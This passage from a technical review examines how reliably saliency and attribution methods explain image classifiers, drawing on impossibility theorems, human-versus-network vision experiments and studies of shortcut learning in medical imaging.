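Raw gradients do better on this narrow task. In the example they are +1 for A and −2 for B, which correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. SHAP and integrated gradients fail here because completeness ties their scores to a baseline that may be very different from the image. However, gradients are not guaranteed to predict the effect of larger changes, such as removing a chest drain.

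### Are these only worst cases?

Nobody deploys a network designed to defeat its own explanation, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem leaves open the possibility that training produces models with informative attributions. But they offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than these points suggest.

One calculation uses a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models, for a range of baselines.

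The other is a set of experiments on trained networks, ten for each of five tables of data and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For 20 test examples per dataset, the team changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions could have predicted how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

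The image experiments are good evidence against trusting the scores of individual pixels, but much weaker evidence against using a heatmap as a rough guide. Each test used ten features, each a single pixel, and one pixel rarely has much influence on a classifier, whereas a radiologist looks at a highlighted region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test whether changing a highlighted region affects the output more than changing an unhighlighted one.

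Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, identified a condition under which the scores are informative. They considered methods that are complete and linear, give zero to any feature the model never uses, and respond smoothly to changes in the model. For a smooth model, the scores from any such method equal the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus an error of at most

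L × d × M / 2

Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the attributions respond to a change in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so the error is zero. But a 320 × 320 radiograph has 102,400 pixels, and with d that large the guarantee is of little use unless the network is extremely close to linear.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, without relying on contrived models, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. A version of the proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. The argument assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose one training run produces a network that relies mostly on the chest drain, and another produces an equally accurate one that relies mostly on the lung edge. A ranking faithful to each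 network would have to change between them, so it would not be stable. The result does not rule out a faithful map of one particular network, but a hospital that checked the map of last year's version could not assume it still held after retraining.

These mathematical limits remove one common reason for believing a heatmap, that its method satisfies attractive axioms, but they don't prove that any given heatmap is wrong.

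### The class activation map as a rearranged score

Grad-CAM scores cells of a feature map instead of pixels, so its limits are different. For networks that go straight from average pooling to the class scores, such as DenseNet-121, we can describe exactly what the Grad-CAM map contains.

As in the Grad-CAM formula, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j. With N cells, a weight wₖ for each map and a constant b, called the bias, the class score is

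z = Σₖ wₖ (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b

The order of addition makes no difference, so the sum over feature maps can come first:

z = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ ) + b

The part in large brackets is the class activation map, Mᵢⱼ. Subtracting b and multiplying by N gives

Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ = N (z − b)

The map's values therefore sum to the number of locations times the difference between the class score and its bias. Zhou and colleagues summed over locations instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so their map's values summed to the class score.

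A network with a 2 × 2 grid and two feature maps is small enough to check by hand. Write the rows of each map with a semicolon between them:

A¹ = [4, 0; 0, 0], with weight 1

A² = [1, 1; 1, 1], with weight −0.5

Both feature maps average 1 and the bias is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The class activation map is [3.5, −0.5; −0.5, −0.5]. Its sum is 2.0, which equals the number of positions in the map multiplied by the difference between the score and the bias, 4 × (0.7 − 0.2).

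If the 4 moves to the bottom right corner, the averages and the score of 0.7 stay the same, but the bright cell moves with the 4. The map therefore adds only location to the score. Location can be useful, because strong evidence from outside the body would be a good reason for suspicion. But the map is not an independent check on the decision, because the same feature maps and weights produce both. If a network mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, the mistake raises the score and brightens the map over the fold. Chapagai and colleagues, who rely on the identity in their chest radiograph study, likewise call the map a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises.

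The heatmap a doctor sees contains less information than the full map. Grad-CAM replaces the three negative cells with zero, which hides the evidence against the finding. Display software then usually rescales the map so that its brightest cell is 1. If every feature value in the example were ten times smaller, the score would drop from 0.7 to 0.25, but the heatmap would look identical.

Networks without a pooling layer at the end can weight each location differently, and Grad-CAM may then get even the locations wrong. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients over the grid. Suppose a feature map is [4, 4; 4, 4] and the class score uses only the top left cell, with weight 1. The average weight is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives all four cells a score of 1,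 although three of them have no effect on the class score. Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives [4, 0; 0, 0]. They proved that it shows the true contributions for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) showed that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that cannot influence a trained network's output. The researchers permanently cut the connections from the lower nine of the 14 rows in the network's last feature grid, then trained it on everyday photographs. The network still performed well, with the correct label among its top five guesses for 87% of images. Grad-CAM nevertheless highlighted objects at the bottom of the picture, which the network could not have used.

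The same experiment shows that a cell corresponds only loosely to a place in the image. Cutting off 64% of the grid made only the bottom 24% of the image irrelevant, because every remaining cell also depends on pixels from a wide area around it.

### Suppressor variables

A map can also be faithful to the model and still mislead people about the disease. Suppose a network judges whether a lung is abnormally white. The brightness of the lung, x₁, depends on disease, z, which is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and on the exposure of the film, η. A patch of shoulder, x₂, depends on the exposure alone:

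x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

A model given only the shoulder value could diagnose the disease no better than chance. But subtracting that value from the lung value removes the effect of exposure and leaves x₁ − x₂ = z, which gives a perfect diagnosis. The shoulder is a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction despite having no statistical association with the outcome being predicted.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the output of a range of explanation methods on a two-feature problem of this form. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor some importance when the two features had correlated noise. Looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice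 that of the informative feature.

If a patient has the disease and the exposure is −3, the lung measures −2 and the shoulder −3. The model's output is −2 − (−3) = 1, which is correct. SHAP measures each feature from its average of zero, so it attributes −2 to the lung and +3 to the shoulder. All the support for the diagnosis appears to come from the shoulder, while the diseased lung seems to count against it.

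A doctor who saw such a map would probably conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and might reject a good model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this problem undermines most of the purposes for which people want explanations. They propose that, at a minimum, a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Testing the model with the shoulder erased would also make the shoulder seem important, because the model performs worse without it.

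Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to the simple models that Rudin prefers. The formula x₁ − x₂ is about as transparent as a model can be, but a reader can't tell from its two equal-sized weights that only one of the features carries information about the disease. The reader also needs to know how the features relate to each other in the data.

A map that marks the shoulder is faithful, because the model does use the shoulder. The map is wrong only if it is read as showing where the signs of disease are, or that the model relies on a shortcut. If someone can name the feature, they can check whether it is a shortcut by comparing images with and without the disease. A chest drain is a shortcut because it is much more common in images with a collapsed lung than in images without one, whereas the average brightness of the shoulder is the same in sick and healthy patients.

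Some methods perform this kind of check automatically. The Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the example gives 1 for the lung and 0 for the shoulder. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which starts from a local explanation such as LIME's and corrects it using training images similar to the one being explained. On artificial images of small block shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal marked fewer irrelevant areas than the other methods. It needs representative training data, which the buyer of a commercial system may not have. Wilming and colleagues worked with a two-feature linear problem and these tests used artificial images, so it remains unclear how much of an ordinary radiograph heatmap is due to suppressors.

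### Defining the task and querying the model

Haufe and colleagues want developers to find out what a particular user needs to know and state it formally before designing a method, then test the method on data where the right answer is known. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the question first, and add that once the task is precise, developers may be able to skip attribution and run the model on altered inputs instead.

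They give a procedure for deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature. It picks n random values of the feature within a distance δ of the original, runs the model on each, and reports sensitivity if the output moves. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, and never faster than a rate L, then the change has to occupy a certain width, which random sampling is likely to hit. The chance of detecting it is

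1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For an output change of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the sensitivity, and five runs together have a 92% chance. Unlike an attribution score, this method comes with a guarantee, and adding runs brings the chance of detection as close to 100% as needed.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that for ten watermark pixels, a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs, so searching every combination of pixels in a radiograph is infeasible. A tester needs far fewer runs to check one meaningful change, such as whether the score for a collapsed lung drops when image-editing software removes the drain. That takes two runs per image, although the result applies only to that edit and depends on the edited image looking realistic.

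Querying also requires someone to suspect the drain first. A heatmap might help by suggesting where to look, even if its scores guarantee nothing, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few runs.

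## Experiments comparing how people and networks use images

Psychologists cannot compute gradients through a person's visual system, so they alter an image, ask people what they see, and infer the visual strategy from the answers. Similar experiments on networks test whether a network that uses the same evidence as people is more accurate, or holds up better when conditions change, which is a hope behind much of the interest in explanation.

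### Faces seen through holes

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a well-known method that shows an image through randomly placed holes with soft edges and records whether the viewer still recognises it. In an early application, *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) tested 45 students on pictures of ten people, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Fifteen named the person, fifteen judged whether the face was male or female, and fifteen judged whether it was expressive.

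Software split each picture into six layers, from coarse shading to fine detail. It kept the coarsest layer as a background, covered the other five with grey, opened holes at random places in each, and added the layers together again. It also adjusted the number of holes so that students were right about 75% of the time. For every place in every layer, the researchers then calculated

P = (correct trials with the place visible) / (all trials with the place visible)

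If part of an eye was visible in 200 trials and the student answered 170 of them correctly, P is 0.85. A place that made no difference would score about 0.75, the overall success rate, so significantly higher values mark the information that helped.

The maps for the same faces differed by task. In the finest layer, students used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a person, the eye on the left of the picture to judge gender, and the mouth to judge expression. They needed 33 holes on average for identity but only 15 for expression. People therefore have no single strategy for looking at a face, so a comparison with a network has to specify the task.

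Bubbles is similar to applying LIME to a person, and it has a similar weakness because the altered images are strange. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, argued that viewers who see only scattered fragments will use whatever is visible, so the method can change the strategy it is meant to measure. They had found one task where this happened. Gosselin and Schyns answered with a face experiment in which strategies seemed to stay roughly the same, but one task without the problem can't rule it out in others. Murray and Gold also pointed out that uninformative parts of an image often sway people's answers. Bubbles will tend to miss these habits, because seeing such a part doesn't make a correct answer more likely.

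### Borrowing a network's map

Bubbles is also slow. Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, needed about 36,000 human trials to make Bubbles maps for 40 images. Their alternative, Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies, takes the map from a network and tests whether it works for people:

1. Choose a network and an attribution method, and compute a map for each image.
2. Keep only the highest-scoring pixels, such as the top 10%, and hide the rest.
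3. Show the masked images to people (or to another network) and record how often they recognise each one.
4. Correlate these success rates, image by image, with the success rates for the full images.

The last step is needed because high accuracy on masked images shows only that the visible pixels are enough to recognize the object. A mask that captures people's strategy should also preserve their mistakes. When the team cut out each object and removed its background, people were right 93% of the time, but the difficulty of the cut-out images correlated only weakly with that of the full images, at 0.38. Bubbles masks lowered accuracy to 83% at one level of masking but raised the correlation to 0.56.

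Muzellec and colleagues computed heatmaps for 11 network architectures with 12 attribution methods. Heatmaps of the same image differed far more between methods than between copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Someone comparing heatmaps made with different methods can therefore easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference in the networks' strategies.

The team first tried the procedure on pairs of networks, where they could compare the maps directly. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the attribution methods that produced similar maps in both networks also tended to produce similar successes and failures on masked images (a correlation of 0.70). Averaged over all pairs, Noise Tunnel Saliency, a close relative of SmoothGrad, gave the strongest agreement in behaviour, at 0.73. The weakest method, Deconvolution, reached 0.66, so the methods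 differed fairly little.

In the human test, 56 people saw each masked image for a tenth of a second and chose between two objects. The maps came from ConvNeXt, the network whose successes and failures best matched people's on full images. With Noise Tunnel Saliency, people were right at least 84% of the time even when only 5% of the pixels were visible, which was significantly better than with Bubbles masks. Their errors also matched the pattern for full images somewhat more closely, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.07). ConvNeXt's results on the masked images predicted people's results on full images about as well as the Bubbles experiment did. That comparison covered only six levels of masking, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

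Two macaques did the same task. A version of ResNet-50 trained without labels matched them best, although one figure caption names ConvNeXt. The network's results followed the monkeys' successes and failures more closely when images were masked with Noise Tunnel Saliency than with Deconvolution. The same was true of signals from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

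MAPS measures whether a heatmap's pixels work for people in the way the full image does. This tests plausibility better than judging by eye whether the heatmap looks sensible, but it does not test whether the heatmap is faithful to the network that produced it. The match with people is also loose, since the best method's lowest correlation was 0.40, which accounts for 16% of the variation between images.

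### The features behind a judgement of likeness

People and networks can give the same answers for different reasons. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, using artificial faces whose three-dimensional shape and surface texture they could set separately. On each of 1,800 trials, a participant saw six random faces, picked the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the likeness on a six-point scale. There were 14 participants and four colleagues.

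The team trained five networks with the same basic architecture on about 3 million generated images, giving each a different goal. One learned to put images of the same person close together, as a face verification system does. Two learned to classify identities, one of them along with other properties of the image. The remaining two were autoencoders, which compress an image and redraw it. One of these was trained to redraw every face from the front, whatever its original pose. For each participant, a linear model predicted the ratings from a network's embeddings.

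The autoencoder that redrew faces from the front predicted people's ratings best, closely followed by the other autoencoder. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped, trial by trial, with those made from the true shape of the face, which suggests that the agreement came from shared features. The three networks trained on identity predicted the ratings less well than the shape measurements alone did, and their embeddings kept less information about face shape. These three had the training goals closest to those of real face matching systems.

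Two other results make "human-like" harder to define. A simple statistical compression of the pixels, with no deep network, predicted people's ratings almost as well as the autoencoders did, so matching those ratings is not good evidence that a model processes faces as people do. The models also predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' ratings did. People judged the same faces in consistently different ways, so anyone who wants a face network to copy human strategy has to choose which people it should copy.

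### More accurate networks, less human maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest comparison. Fel and colleagues compared gradient maps from 84 networks with human maps from ClickMe, an online game in which a player marks the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, while a computer partner tries to name the object from those parts alone. ClickMe covers 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images. They divided each correlation between network and human maps by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players, so that 100% would mean a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

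DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement with the human maps, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had 22% agreement, the same as BagNet33, which was only 63% accurate. The average of all the human maps, roughly a blob in the centre of the picture, agreed with individual human maps better than half the networks did.

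Raw gradients are erratic in deep networks, so part of this decline could come from the maps. In a second experiment that did not use the maps, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels revealed, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture contained an animal. The networks did the same task. Again, the more accurate networks were generally less like people in how their success rose as more pixels appeared, and BagNet33 was the most like people.

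Later work, much of it from the same laboratory, has found the same reversal. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) examined hundreds of networks. As accuracy increased, agreement with ClickMe maps first rose and then dropped sharply. The networks' ability to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys followed a similar pattern, peaking in one dataset at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

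Other kinds of agreement do improve. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that larger, more accurate networks are better at predicting many aspects of primate behaviour. Across their 11 networks, Muzellec and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and similarity to people's successes and failures. People and networks can fail on the same images even when they use different parts of them.

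Accuracy alone does not seem to determine how human-like a network is. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the training goal. The goals ranged from predicting labels to learning which images are probable, with nine mixtures in between. In each of six comparisons with people, including ClickMe, the most human-like network was trained on a mixture.

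### Shape, texture and arrangement

People and networks can also use different properties of the same place in an image, which maps do not show. A widely cited experiment used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and its results suggested that convolutional networks favour texture while people favour shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture also covered the background, and that participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

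Burgert and colleagues instead removed one property at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. They used 9 pieces to disrupt overall shape and 36 to disrupt local shape as well. The table shows the share of original accuracy that 20 people and three of the networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
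|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic network depended heavily on local shape, and better training removed much of the difference from people without changing the architecture.

Disrupting shape generally did less damage to networks trained on five collections of medical images than to those trained on everyday photographs. Removing colour did a lot of damage in most of the collections, though this result does not apply to the chest radiographs, which are greyscale. Reducing texture did moderate damage for tissue slides and blood cells but little for retinas and skin lesions. No doctors took part, so the experiment can't show whether these networks differed from a pathologist or dermatologist,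 who may well use colour too. It does show that a strategy measured on photographs of dogs and cars is a poor standard for a medical network. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning that pushing skin lesion classifiers to rely more on shape could be counterproductive.

People also rely heavily on configuration, the arrangement of parts relative to each other, to tell faces apart. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, built patterns out of four handwritten letters. The patterns differed in their letters in one task and only in the letters' positions in the other. Networks learned both tasks and recognised rotated or shrunken versions of new patterns. When the researchers substituted unfamiliar letters, performance fell markedly on the letter task but not on the arrangement task. Networks trained with both cues available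 did much better when later given arrangement alone than when given letters alone.

Networks trained on photographs of faces showed the same preference, recognising computer-generated faces better when the spacing of the features differed than when the features themselves did. Networks trained on everyday objects did not. Each test used only a handful of faces, but *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* also found that two face-trained networks detected changes in both features and arrangement. Jang and colleagues had rotated and resized the training images, which favours cues that survive those changes. The training task led the networks to develop a human-like strategy without any data on how people look at faces.

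### Whether a human-like strategy helps

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) report the strongest supporting correlation in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scored a point only if it recognised both. Across 86 networks, this score correlated with accuracy on noisy images (0.81) and with a tendency to use the object instead of the background (0.76). Two vision transformers scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams despite both having about 75% accuracy on ImageNet.

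The networks also differed in their training data and goals, so either could be the real cause of the robustness. Three techniques known to make networks favour shape over texture barely changed the anagram score. How human-like a network appears also depends on the measure. BagNet33 was the most human-like network in Fel and colleagues' animal experiment, yet it recognised both pictures in only 5.5% of the anagrams, because its units respond only to small patches and cannot register how distant parts fit together.

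Changing a network's strategy and then measuring its performance is a more direct test. Fel and colleagues did this with a training method they call the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Loss = classification error + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖Nᵢ⁺ − Hᵢ⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

Nᵢ is the network's gradient map for a training image and Hᵢ is the human map, both blurred to scale i and standardised. The plus sign means only above-average areas count. The last term discourages large weights θ, and the two λ values set how much each penalty matters. The network is therefore trained to classify the object correctly while its output is most sensitive to the places people marked.

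For a vision transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by 4%. Two other networks made similar gains, while a fourth, EfficientNetB0, agreed much more with people but was hardly more accurate. The rise in agreement was expected because the training rewarded it. The harmonized transformer also became more like people in the animal experiment, which was not used in training. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks respond to adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to cause errors) in a more human-like way and better predict the activity of monkey neurons.

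This is good evidence that human attention can improve a classifier of everyday photographs. There is much less evidence for faces and medical scans. Fel and colleagues cite CYBORG, which builds human saliency into the loss and which its developers used to detect computer-generated faces. Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a different task, and the training maps for it would have to mark what people compare between the two images. For scans, the maps would have to come from radiologists or pathologists, whose time is expensive.

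Training a network to match experts' attention could also remove any advantage it has over them. Fel and colleagues note reports of networks that outperform people on biomedical tasks where biological evidence establishes the right answer. Such a network must be using something people miss, or using the same evidence better. Linsley and colleagues, who want more human-like networks for studying the brain, say that inhuman strategies may be highly valuable in biomedical image analysis.

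A human-like strategy is therefore not necessary for reliability. ConvNeXt's 85.8% accuracy is weaker support for this than it seems, because ImageNet also contains shortcuts, which Fel and colleagues think may explain part of the recent gains in accuracy. A human-like strategy is not sufficient either, since BagNet33 makes human-like decisions but is only 63% accurate. Even a network trained to attend where radiologists look for a collapsed lung could be detecting a chest drain that crosses the same spot.

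## Experiments on whether explanations reveal shortcuts

In three of the best-known discoveries of shortcuts in medical networks, researchers learned from a performance test that something was wrong, and used heatmaps only afterwards. People still often cite these cases as reasons to require explanations.

### Hospital tokens, shoulder position and surgical ink

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the same type of network as CheXNet on radiographs from two hospital systems, the NIH and Mount Sinai in New York. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two systems combined, but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. It was also lower when the two training systems were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

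The likely reason is that the network could tell the two hospitals' images apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would score 0.861 on the combined set but only 0.5 within either hospital.

The team then trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Heatmaps of this second network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 cells in the heatmap's grid were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Since the heatmaps explain the hospital detector, they show only that the cue was available, not whether the pneumonia detector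 used it.

The evidence that a pneumonia network uses the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment by Zech and colleagues. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana had only 39 cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap widened steadily as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia.

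DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a type of model that many teams had built early in the pandemic, trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Their version used 408 positive radiographs from journal figures and websites, and negative ones from the NIH. The network's performance fell by half on radiographs from Spain. The drop persisted when they used simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

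Explanations then helped identify the shortcuts. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the diaphragm. The team also trained a generative network to alter negative radiographs to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, the markers and the brightness of the borders.

Finally, they edited the radiographs by hand. When they swapped the markers between a negative and a positive image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top of the picture, where shoulders tend to be in the positive set, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These effects were significantly larger than those of moving random patches of the same size.

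Of the three cases, this one supports heatmaps best. An external test cannot identify which cue a network relies on, and few testers would have thought to check shoulder position. DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. For example, networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the original and new hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. But a heatmap might not expose that shortcut either. Breast tissue overlaps the lower lungs on a radiograph, so a heatmap highlighting that area could mean the network was detecting sex or disease.

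Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion before a biopsy, so markings may be more common in training images of melanoma. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on photographs of 130 lesions with and without violet ink. Ink raised the number of harmless moles that the network called melanoma from 17 to 58 out of 107. The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so that figure alone would not have shown how large the increase in false positives was.

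Heatmaps also highlighted the ink, but the paired photographs had already shown its effect. Cropping the pictures to the lesion reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than the 17 for unmarked skin. Something else around the lesions may also have caused false alarms, or the network may work better when the lesion fills the frame.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and redrawing the heatmap at each step. If a method produces the same heatmap after the weights have changed, that heatmap cannot show what the network learned. In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂),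 so it changes when the weights do.

Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. Both methods' maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

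With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible long afterwards. The outline persists because the method scales each score by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Someone who looked only at the brightness of the map could easily miss that the network no longer worked.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. Their network memorised the random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The integrated gradients maps still outlined the handwritten digits clearly, so an analyst could have mistaken them for maps from a working network.

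Whether a method passes depends partly on how researchers run the test. On one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that results vary with how the weights are randomised. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of network.

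*RoentMod* (2025), which describes a tool for editing chest radiographs, says such results suggest that saliency maps capture edges and similar patterns instead of the model's decision process. This claim is too broad, since some methods passed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and the impossibility theorems for attribution apply to some methods whose maps do depend on it.

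### Planted shortcuts

Nobody knows for certain what a network uses in real data, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the shortcuts themselves for *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their motivating example was an engineer who receives a model for knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs.

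The team worked with hand radiographs (sorted into five age groups), knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a signal to the training images of one class, such as the letters "MGH" on the hands of children before puberty. Other models learned from images with a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a score:

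score = P(model predicts class j after the signal is added | it did not predict j before)

If adding the tag changes 90 out of 100 predictions to "before puberty", the score is 0.90. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those scoring below 0.10 for every signal and class counted as sound.

The team then compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the averages for the hospital tag on hand radiographs.

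| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

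The top row represents the case where an engineer suspects the tag and looks at tagged images. The maps highlight the tag, but the bottom row shows that they highlight it almost as strongly when the model ignores it. For dog breeds, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested watermarks and image lightness, likewise concludes that a feature's salience drives explanations, not how informative the feature is for the task.

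The second row represents an engineer who suspects nothing and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their figures support this less clearly than the team suggests, because a similarity of 0.37 means the maps of the faulty and sound models did differ. However, the engineer has no sound model to compare with hers, and a map of an untagged hand cannot show a tag. For the blurred background, no method worked reliably even when the team knew what to look for.

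The team also tested two explanation methods that do not use heatmaps. In the first, a concept-based method called TCAV, the user names a concept and supplies example images of it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the team tested only medical concepts, the rankings for faulty and sound models looked alike. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Tagged images ranked higher when the team asked about a tagged image, so the user again had to know which image to choose.

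Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, judged whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without explanations, the median rating of a faulty model was 4. Among people who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered it to 3, so people became less sure of the model but did not reject it. With the warning, only TCAV brought the median down to 2.

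Heatmaps work better for checking whether a shortcut has been removed, when someone already knows where the cue is. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect smiles in face photographs in which smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. The network's heatmaps showed considerable weight on the area around the tie. One method of removing the tie from the network's internal calculations almost eliminated that weight. Moving the decision threshold left the maps unchanged, as expected, because it does not alter what the network computes. The researchers had drawn a box around the tie in advance, so the experiment does not show that the maps would have led them to it.

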